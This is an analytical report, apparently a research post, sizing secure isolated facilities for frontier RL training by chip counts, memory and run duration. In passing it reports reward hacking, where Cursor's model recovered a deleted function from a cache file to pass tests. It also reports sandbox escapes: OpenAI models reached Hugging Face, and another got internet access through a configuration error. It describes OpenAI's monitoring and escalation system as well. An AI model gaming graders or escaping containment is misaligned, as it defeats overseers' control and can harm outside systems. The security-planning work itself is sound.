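The most useful recent figure for sizing an enclave is an upper limit from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, some of them far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

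The RL stage of most 2026 Claude models therefore took less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its share of training. If it matched pretraining, it took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic now recommends that regulators lower their compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation. The total training compute of at least some Claude models must therefore be between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

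An upper limit in FLOP does not by itself limit the number of chips, because chip time also depends on utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 35 million H100-hours. At 10 percent it would take 139 million, which is more than the chip time suggested above for Grok 4's RL.

McCandlish's word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who has written many estimates of frontier training runs, points out that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. These are Anthropic's most capable models, and the ones a developer would be most likely to put in an enclave.

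Still, the figure shows how slowly training runs have grown. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. So most 2026 Claude models used less than about five times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

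Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the RL stage, so it cannot be used to measure how much RL a model had. But comparing loss with capability scores does show how much the later stages contribute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149.

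OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which uses OpenAI's data on 13 models. If OpenAI achieved this by using more compute for pretraining, RL may have become a smaller share of its training compute while growing in absolute terms. Better data or algorithms could also explain the faster decline, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to separate these causes. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale post-training.

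Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. A regular breakdown by training stage would settle most of the questions in this section. For now, the experience of people outside the largest companies is some evidence that the absolute scale has grown. Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on open models, warned in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

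### Why the tenfold jumps had to end

RL compute grew about tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued that growth at this rate could continue only while RL was a small part of the total. Suppose RL accounts for a share *s* of a model's training compute and the developer increases it tenfold while leaving pretraining alone. Total compute then grows by a factor of

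1 + 9*s*

When RL is 1 percent of training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 9 percent. When RL is half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Beyond that point, RL can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing roughly fourfold a year.

RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or 0.25 orders of magnitude a month, while the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, or 0.05 a month, so the gap closes by 0.2 orders of magnitude a month. If RL started at 10^23 FLOP in January 2025, about three orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, it would catch up after 15 months, in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up by 2026, perhaps within a year of its essay.

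The basic claim has held up. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have reached about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by December 2026. A run of that size would occupy more than 50 million H100s for a month at 40 percent utilisation, which is more than fifty times the capacity of Colossus 2. No run has come close to that size. Cursor's case is also consistent with the claim. Cursor could multiply its RL compute by 20 on a fixed base model while RL was a small part of the total, but its next large step involves ten times the total compute and a new round of pretraining.

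The second part of the forecast, that RL would keep growing about fourfold a year, looks less secure. At that rate, a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model in early 2025 would have had a successor of more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and most Claude models are well short of that. Lack of money does not explain the shortfall. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter. Most of the money evidently goes to other uses, including serving customers and running experiments.

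So Anthropic could do RL runs many times larger than those of most 2026 Claude models. An enclave built for today's runs could become too small within a year if the company decided that larger ones were worthwhile. How likely that is depends on what Anthropic would gain from more RL.

### What a larger RL run buys

Ord thinks more RL compute brings very little improvement. He starts from two OpenAI charts that plot o1's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, meaning the amount of thinking the finished model does per question. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the slope. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude, so moving from 20 to 80 percent through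 RL would take 10,000 times more compute.

Ord checked this against OpenAI's chart for o3, where four orders of magnitude more RL raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent. He then extended the argument to the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more inference gave the same improvement. Doubling those three orders of magnitude again gives a millionfold increase in RL. Ord estimates that the industry had already made one such increase by October 2025, and that it at most doubled total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, a second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by about a million. He concluded that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be affordable, but that cheap scaling would end there.

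If Ord is right, RL runs will not grow much larger than pretraining, and an enclave designed for runs of equal size would remain large enough for some time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on a task a model can already solve. But it argues that RL also makes tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, and that a comparison based on one mathematics contest does not measure that benefit.

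Epoch AI mainly objects that the evidence is thin, because Ord read slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it used so little compute, and algorithms and tasks have probably improved since then. As an example of such improvement, Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, whose recommended recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1.

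Doubling the slope would overturn Ord's figure, since it would halve the orders of magnitude and bring 10,000 down to 100, the same as for inference. But OpenAI hasn't published the algorithm behind o1, so we don't know whether ScaleRL would have improved on it. Epoch AI itself notes that the study was done at a much smaller scale than o1 and o3. Epoch AI's objection is a good reason to distrust 10,000, but weak evidence for any particular replacement.

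The study offers a better way to think about returns than a straight line. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to the results of each run:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the RL compute used so far, *R*₀ is the score before RL, *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, *C*mid is the compute at which the run has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* equal to 1, a tenfold increase in compute from *C*mid takes the run from 50 to 91 percent of the possible gain, and a second tenfold increase takes it to 99 percent. The first increase therefore adds about five times as much as the second. Near the middle, the curve looks straight on a logarithmic compute axis, and Ord presumes that OpenAI's charts show this part.

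The researchers found that some design choices raise the ceiling *A*, while others mostly change how fast a run approaches it. With a stable recipe, they could fit the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters and forecast the second half well. A larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the small model's final score with about a sixth of the RL compute.

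For a given model and set of tasks, more RL compute is mostly wasted beyond a certain point, which a developer can estimate in advance. A larger base model raises the ceiling, which is one reason to expect pretraining and RL to grow together. New tasks have their own scaling curves, and Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and code.

The supply of suitable tasks may therefore limit RL more than the supply of chips does. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2025, and Cursor has shown one way to address it. As Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor created harder ones during the run, for instance by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it so that the program's tests passed. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. But the model found ways to cheat,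 and once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. When a model learns to exploit its grader, further training can raise its score without making it a better programmer.

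## Hardware footprint: trainers, rollout fleets and environments

The footprint of an RL run is the set of machines it uses at the same time. Total compute is only a rough guide to its size, because the number of chips also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish and how much work each chip does per hour.

### What each part needs

The trainer's chips work as a single machine. Each holds a piece of the model, and they exchange results many times during every update, so they need a very fast network, normally inside one building. The trainer also needs far more memory per weight than the other parts, because it stores the optimiser state, running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight.

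The rollout fleet is a collection of independent servers. One copy of a large model has to span several chips with fast links between them, but separate copies don't need to communicate. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026), a talk from the cloud company Modal, calls one copy, or a small local group of copies, a "serving island". Each island receives a version of the weights and returns finished rollouts. If an island fails, the software can send its work to another.

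The environments need processors, memory, disks and a connection to the rollout fleet, but they need no AI chips and hold no weights. There can be a great many of them.

### Why generating rollouts takes most of the chips

Large RL runs use more chips to generate rollouts than to train the model, even though training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it (6 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 2). *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model with about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The company's largest RL job used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, with 4,096 generating rollouts and 768 training the model, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. The ratio varies with the job, and this one is at the top of the range Microsoft AI gives.

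The main reason, which also slowed DeepSeek's run, is that a chip writing text token by token spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. A recent Nvidia chip can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Microsoft AI stored each weight in two bytes, so a single rollout needs about one operation per byte, and a chip serving only that rollout would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for weights. Serving about 300 rollouts at once would keep the chip busy, because it would use each weight about 300 times per read.

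In practice even 300 is too few. Half the layers of Microsoft's model send each token through 8 of 512 "experts" (separate blocks of weights), so an average expert handles one token in 64. To give every expert 300 tokens at a time, one copy of the model would need about 19,000 rollouts in progress.

Memory usually runs out first. For each rollout, the chips store a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Thirteen of the model's 78 layers look back over the whole text, and each of them keeps 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 53 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for a rollout of 128,000 tokens. A batch of 19,000 rollouts of that length would fill the memory of about 450 GB300s. Microsoft AI identifies this cache as the main bottleneck in tasks where the model writes one long answer. The trainer avoids the problem because the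 text already exists, so the trainer can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads a weight.

Much of what the fleet generates also takes up capacity without ever reaching the trainer. Microsoft's software starts with 16 attempts at a task and drops the task if the share that pass is outside a set range. Otherwise it generates 128 more and checks the pass rate again.

These effects combine in a simple formula:

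rollout chips / trainer chips = (2 × *G* / *u*ᵣ) / (6 × *T* / *u*ₜ)

*G* is the number of tokens generated, *T* is the number trained on, and *u*ᵣ and *u*ₜ are the utilisation of the rollout fleet and the trainer. Microsoft's ratio of 5.3 requires *G*/*T* multiplied by *u*ₜ/*u*ᵣ to equal 16. It would, for example, if half of the generated tokens were dropped before training, the trainer ran at 32 percent utilisation and the fleet ran at 4 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but 4 percent is within the range that DeepSeek's figures imply for R1.

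The models that grade and monitor rollouts also need chips, and Lambert notes that frontier developers rely heavily on such graders. His slides include a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In that estimate, the share used for post-training and RL rises from 5 to 55 percent between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 percent. The estimate covers everything the two companies run, including experiments, so it does not give the size of any one RL run. The estimate is compatible with the modest FLOP totals Anthropic has disclosed, partly because chips that generate rollouts do little arithmetic per hour.

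### Why the parts can sit far apart

In the simplest design, the trainer waits for the slowest rollout in each batch, and the rollout fleet then waits for the new weights. Most large runs in 2026 are asynchronous. The trainer uses whatever rollouts have finished, while the fleet keeps generating with slightly old weights until newer ones arrive. Microsoft AI runs its large training jobs this way and keeps the simpler method mainly for small experiments and debugging.

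The drawback is that the model learns from attempts made by an earlier version of itself. This staleness can make training unstable if the versions drift too far apart. To limit it, Cursor sends new weights often and lets the fleet load them in the middle of a rollout, so that later tokens come from a more recent model (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Once the trainers and the rollout fleet don't have to wait for each other, the distance between them matters much less, provided that the weight updates are small enough to send over an ordinary connection. Jiang explains that a developer who keeps the whole run in one cluster needs enough chips, in one region, on a fast network and available immediately. Each requirement is manageable, but all four are hard to meet together. Moving the rollout fleet elsewhere helps because most of the chips no longer have to meet the last three.

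Developers spread their runs across sites because chips are scarce in any one place, but the method allows them to use a single site. An enclave's owner would need to have the whole rollout fleet in one place before the run began, and could not rent more chips elsewhere halfway through.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2, from March 2026, is an extreme case of spreading RL across separate services and regions. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and split RL into four services: training, rollout generation, environments and evaluation. The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four.

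Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, generated Cursor's rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster downloaded the updates from shared cloud storage and rebuilt the current weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. This arrangement was very far from a secure enclave, since Fireworks held complete copies of Cursor's model on two continents.

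The separation kept the training job running through many partial or full outages in Cursor's rollout and environment services. The trainer also had spare machines running and could replace a faulty one without stopping. An enclave would need its own spares, because hardware failures are routine at this size. Microsoft AI reports that with thousands of rollout chips, individual copies of the model regularly crash, hang or slow down.

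Evaluation also adds to the footprint. To test the model partway through training, Cursor's software moves GPUs to a temporary deployment and sends the current weights there. These machines hold the same valuable weights as the rollout fleet.

The environments run on Anyrun, Cursor's own platform. Each one is a separate virtual machine that can hold a full software development setup, including a web browser and a graphical desktop. Cursor divided the run among several Anyrun clusters. A single cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second, a speed Cursor needs because demand comes in bursts.

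Anyrun can also copy a running environment, including its memory, so Cursor can resume a long rollout from a saved point if the training job fails. A virtual machine often needs far more processing power while starting than afterwards, so Anyrun measures the actual load on each server and places more virtual machines on it than it could support if they all hit peak load at once.

The model also uses some services outside the virtual machines. A proxy controls the machines' internet access, and tools such as code search run on a duplicate of the servers behind Cursor's commercial product. A developer that wanted equally realistic tasks in an isolated facility would have to bring in copies of such services too.

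Cursor's account of its infrastructure for Composer 2 shows one way to lay out a run, but it gives no chip count, so we can't tell from it how large the run was.

### MiniMax M4

The Chinese company MiniMax released M4 in early December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active, and can work with up to 1 million tokens of text at once. *Forge V2.0* (2026), MiniMax's post about the RL system behind M4, refers to RL "at 3T parameters, a 1M context window, and 10,000-accelerator cluster scale".

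The figure of 10,000 is more likely to be the capacity of a system that many runs shared than the size of one run. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. *MiniMax一直在说的AI原生基建，到底有啥特别的？* (前沿装备志, 2026) reports that over about two months the company used computing power on the scale of 10,000 accelerators to train 30 to 40 models or run experiments at the same time. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it fits the 28 specialists. An even split among 35 jobs would give each fewer than 300 accelerators. The split was probably uneven, and the largest job may have used several times that.

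Training specialist models and combining them has become common. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their output and finished with a light round of RL. Lambert describes this as the typical recipe of 2026. The size of an enclave would therefore depend partly on scheduling, because a developer could train the specialists at the same time on a large site, or one after another on a smaller site that would be occupied for longer.

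Accelerators also differ widely in computing power and memory. M4 runs on several types of chip, including Huawei's 950DT, which according to MiniMax has 13 percent of the GB300's computing power and half its memory. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, a 950DT counts as about a third of an H100. Ten thousand accelerators could therefore equal about 3,000 to 25,000 H100s, depending on the mix.

But computing power is not a good measure of how fast a chip generates rollouts. MiniMax reports that, at the same output speed, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of a rival model, Kimi K3.1, on the GB300. The comparison involves two different models, so the result reflects M4's design more than the chips. M4 reads only a small part of the earlier text for each new token and keeps most of its KV cache on solid-state drives. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) presents using Chinese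 chips for inference as MiniMax's way to keep expanding RL when it cannot get enough of the best hardware.

MiniMax used 20 percent as much compute for M4's RL as for its pretraining. RL and evaluation together account for 30 to 40 percent of the company's research and development compute. According to 前沿装备志, MiniMax made its RL system about five times faster for M4 and plans to raise RL's share of compute to 50 percent for the next model.

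The table sets these runs beside DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Run | Total parameters | AI chips | How the developer arranged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 671 billion | 512 H800s | The same chips took turns at generating, scoring and training |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | 1.04 trillion | GPUs in three regions | Separate trainer and rollout fleet, with rollouts in the US and Europe |
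| MAI-Thinking-1, largest RL job (June 2026) | about 1 trillion | 4,864 GB300s | 4,096 for rollouts and 768 for training (5.3 to 1) |
| MiniMax M4 (December 2026) | 2.74 trillion | About 10,000 accelerators of several types | Probably shared by dozens of jobs |

Microsoft's run is the most useful case for sizing an enclave, because the company reported both how many chips it used and how they were divided, and because the model learned to reason without copying a stronger one. Microsoft AI pretrained the model on about 8,000 GB200s, which are close to the GB300 in speed at 16-bit precision. The RL job therefore needed roughly 60 percent as many chips as pretraining, so moving only RL into an enclave would have made the protected site considerably smaller, though it would still have needed thousands of chips.

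The model was not at the frontier, though. In Microsoft's tests, it roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model. xAI's Grok 4 run could draw on a cluster of 200,000 chips, about 16 times Microsoft's roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents. The published cases are a better guide to the proportions of a frontier run than to its size.

### How many environments run at once

The number of environments in use at any moment depends on how many rollouts start and how long they last:

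environments in use = rollouts started per day × average duration in days

Lambert's slides reproduce a Microsoft AI chart that covers 1 million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes in mathematics and science, 58 minutes in web development, and 93 minutes in software engineering, where the model went through 249 rounds of acting and reading the result. If all 1 million had been 93-minute software engineering tasks, about 65,000 environments would have been running at once. The true number was probably lower, because many tasks were short and some needed no virtual machine. But a few very long rollouts could raise the average time above the median, which would increase the number.

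If each environment needs two virtual processors and a server provides 256, the 65,000 environments would fit on about 500 servers, a modest addition to a site with nearly 5,000 AI chips.

Longer tasks could change this. 凤凰网科技 describes a demonstration in which M4 worked for 24 hours and used tools more than 4,000 times to build a web browser of about 120,000 lines of code. If training rollouts lasted that long, running 1 million a day would keep 1 million environments running at once, on nearly 8,000 servers. MiniMax already writes of "million-scale sandboxes" for M4, which could mean a million at once or a million over all of training.

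Slow environments also tie up AI chips. According to 前沿装备志, 30 percent of RL time is spent on ordinary processors. While one rollout waits for tests to finish, the chips can work on others, but only if enough are in progress. The waiting rollout's cache also has to stay in memory or move to a drive and back. This gives developers a reason to buy fast processors for the environments, even though they are a small part of the site.

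### The memory floor

A run cannot use fewer chips than it takes to hold the model. For the rollout fleet, the minimum is one copy of the weights. The trainer needs about 16 bytes for each weight in a standard setup: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the optimiser that Cursor used to update all of Composer 2's weights. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, this gives the following minimum:

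| What has to fit in memory | Size | H100s (80 GB each) | GB300s (288 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout copy, half a byte per weight | 0.5 TB | 7 | 2 |
| Rollout copy, one byte per weight | 1 TB | 13 | 4 |
| Rollout copy, two bytes per weight | 2 TB | 25 | 7 |
| Trainer, 16 bytes per weight | 16 TB | 200 | 56 |

A developer could therefore fit a trillion-parameter run on a little over 200 H100s or about 60 GB300s, fewer than the 72 that Nvidia puts in one rack. A working system needs more, because the table leaves out the KV cache and the intermediate results that the trainer stores during an update.

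DeepSeek's total memory was fairly close to the minimum. R1's 671 billion parameters would take about 11 TB at 16 bytes each, and its 512 chips had about 41 TB in total, which helps explain why DeepSeek had to unload one set of models before loading the next. M4's trainer alone would need at least about 44 TB. Three hundred Huawei 950DTs, each with half the memory of a GB300, would have about 43 TB. So the 30 to 40 jobs that MiniMax ran at once are very unlikely to have all been full-sized M4 runs on equal shares of such chips, unless the company stored the optimiser state more compactly.

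With two bytes per weight for the rollout copy, the minimum is 63 GB300s. Microsoft used 77 times as many because it needed the speed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, a month's work on Microsoft's full system would take more than six years on 63 GB300s. An enclave of one or two racks could therefore hold and train a trillion-parameter model, but the model would be obsolete long before a run of that size finished.

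## Duration: how many days an isolated facility would be occupied

The RL runs with published calendar times lasted one to six weeks. An isolated facility would be occupied for longer, perhaps three times as long, because trial runs, monitoring and pauses also take up time.

Three measures of time are easy to confuse here. Chip time, in GPU-hours, largely determines what a run costs. Calendar time is the number of days from the start of one run to its end. Occupancy is the number of days for which the facility is unavailable for anything else, including restarts, pauses, evaluations and repeat runs. If a cluster works on a single run throughout, calendar time follows from chip time:

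calendar days = GPU-hours / (number of chips × 24)

There is no such formula for occupancy, and developers rarely report it. DeepSeek-R1's twelve days on 512 chips, for example, are calendar time.

### How long documented runs took

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that MiniMax completed a full RL run of M1, a predecessor of M4, within three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about $0.53 million. That cost is consistent with the run's length, since 21 days on 512 GPUs is about 258,000 GPU-hours, or $516,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

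The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has published unusually detailed figures for its Olmo 3 models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that RL for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 68,500 GPU-hours to generate rollouts and 27,400 to train on them. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, Ai2 resumed the run after releasing the model, training for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. The original run probably also used 224 GPUs, because a split of 160 for rollouts and 64 for training would match its 2.5 to 1 ratio of rollout to training GPU-hours. If so, the original run took about 18 days, and the whole run, including the extension, took about 39.

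Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, on a cluster of 512 H200s. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the work took two months, including supervised fine-tuning, RL and multiple trial runs. Because it covers all of this work, the two-month figure is the only one from these cases that comes close to measuring how long a facility would be occupied. The RL run used 480 of the chips, with 352 generating rollouts and 128 training. Each step took about 1,500 seconds, so the cluster could complete around 58 steps a day.

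| Run | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s | up to 21 | up to 258,000 | One full RL run |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 224 H100s (inferred) | about 18 (inferred) | 95,900 | The original RL run |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 224 GPUs | 21 | 113,000 | The extension only |
| INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s | about 60 | about 737,000 | Fine-tuning, RL and trial runs |

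Developers partly choose when a run ends. INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped, and the company planned to continue. Ai2's extension raised its model's AIME score by more than 5 points. If Ai2 had booked an enclave for the original 18 days, it would have needed a second, longer booking for the extension.

All of these runs were small. Microsoft's largest RL job used nearly ten times as many chips as MiniMax-M1, and the leading American laboratories don't publish how many days their runs take. For larger runs, there are only loose upper limits on duration, such as the 142 days between Grok 3 and Grok 4 or MiniMax's two months of work on M4.

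Still, the days in the table are probably a better guide to frontier runs than the chip counts, because a developer with a release date in mind can add chips to a larger run to keep it from taking too long, up to a point.

### Why more chips do not shorten a run in proportion

An RL run is a sequence of updates, and each update needs rollouts from a recent version of the model. A developer can spread the rollouts for one update over many chips, but it has to make the updates in order. Extra chips also do little to speed up any single rollout, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

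Adding chips also makes each one less productive, because rollout chips work efficiently only when each serves many rollouts at once. With twice as many chips and the same number of rollouts, each chip serves half as many rollouts and produces fewer tokens per hour. The run finishes sooner but uses more chip time in total.

The slowest rollouts can leave chips idle. In Ai2's run, rollouts averaged just over 10,000 tokens, but some approached the limit of 32,768. The trainer's chips sat idle about 75 percent of the time waiting for rollouts, which wasted roughly a fifth of the run's total chip time. This happened even though Ai2 already used asynchronous training and its software gave each chip a new rollout as soon as an old one finished. Morrison and colleagues write that allocating more chips to generation does not fully solve the problem.

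Better software can shorten a run as much as a larger cluster can. Prime Intellect loaded new weights into the rollout fleet while rollouts were in progress, as Cursor does. Without this, each step took more than twice as long on the same chips.

Asynchronous training loosens this sequence only so far. Prime Intellect discarded rollouts that fell more than eight updates behind. This kind of limit implies a minimum length for the run, however many chips the developer has:

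shortest run = number of updates × duration of a rollout / updates a rollout may span

The table applies this to a run of 1,000 updates. The first row assumes the model writes 100 tokens a second. The other rows use Microsoft's median for software engineering tasks and the 24 hours of MiniMax's M4 demonstration.

| Rollout | Duration | Shortest run if every update waits for its rollouts | Shortest run if a rollout may span eight updates |
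|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 tokens of reasoning | 11 minutes | 8 days | 1 day |
| Software engineering task | 93 minutes | 65 days | 8 days |
| Day-long project | 24 hours | 1,000 days | 125 days |

For mathematics and short programming problems, the minimum run time is low enough that a developer can shorten the run considerably by adding chips. INTELLECT-3's steps took 25 minutes each, far longer than the minimum step time for such problems. For day-long tasks, the minimum run time is about four months, even with unlimited hardware.

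Developers can work around this, but each method has drawbacks. They can tolerate more staleness, which carries some risk of making training unstable. They can put more rollouts into each update and make fewer updates, but the benefit of larger batches eventually diminishes. Or they can discard the slowest rollouts, but then the model learns mostly from attempts that finish quickly. If RL moves towards much longer tasks, enclave runs may become longer as well as larger.

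### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A run can also stop for reasons unrelated to hardware, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety policy.

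OpenAI said in a statement on 18 August that, immediately after the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

During the two-week pause in RL training, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold on 18 August, while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained stopped until OpenAI could move them to stricter isolation, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

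OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later releases.

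A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that RL training of frontier models resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred.

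It is unclear whether the largest planned run has started. OpenAI's October announcement covered frontier RL training in general, and neither BNN Bloomberg nor KSL mentions that run.

The two pauses add up to about 25 days in one quarter. During a pause that long in an enclave, the developer could in principle save the run's state and use the chips for something else. But OpenAI stopped many workloads at once because it doubted the safety of the environment they shared, and an enclave with that problem would have to stand idle. Two idle weeks on a system the size of Microsoft's would leave 1.6 million GPU-hours unused, about six times what MiniMax-M1's whole RL run used.

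An air gap would make some of these pauses less likely. The September incident depended on a route to the internet, which an enclave wouldn't have. But operators would still have to pause the run and investigate if a model was trying to get out, and repairs inside an air-gapped building would probably take longer.

### The time that monitoring takes

OpenAI's statement also describes a monitoring system that adds to the compute each run uses. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

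OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads.

A developer could add chips for monitoring or accept a longer run. With Microsoft's 4,096 rollout chips, it would need about 820 more to avoid slowing the run. If the site had no room for them, the existing chips would have to handle both rollouts and monitoring, and a 30-day run limited by its rollouts would take 36 days. These figures treat compute and chip time as equivalent, which may overstate the extra chips or days needed, because a monitor that reads finished text uses chips about as efficiently as a trainer does.

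### Trial runs on the protected model

Trial runs could add far more to occupancy than monitoring does. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, but this is a lower bound because Epoch AI could not subtract the research behind those models from the total.

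If all of this research had to happen in the enclave, the other work accompanying a 30-day final run would fill the site for 312 days at OpenAI's ratio, 133 at MiniMax's and 244 at Z.ai's. In practice, some of it could be done elsewhere, because the totals include basic research, synthetic data generation, pretraining experiments and work on small models, most of which would not involve the protected weights.

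Epoch AI cautions that these are shares of spending, not FLOP, and that research workloads tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is the more useful measure for an enclave because it follows chip time.

Ai2 recorded 1.41 million GPU-hours of RL across all the Olmo 3 models, of which the final runs used only 115,000. Ai2 used about 11 GPU-hours on development for every GPU-hour of final RL, compared with about two for pretraining. During RL development, researchers tried different reward designs, ways of generating rollouts and training settings. A company with a settled method might need fewer trials, but Epoch AI's figures give little reason to expect a large difference.

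At Ai2's ratio, occupancy depends on how much of that development uses the protected model:

occupancy = length of final run × (1 + 11 × share of development on the protected model)

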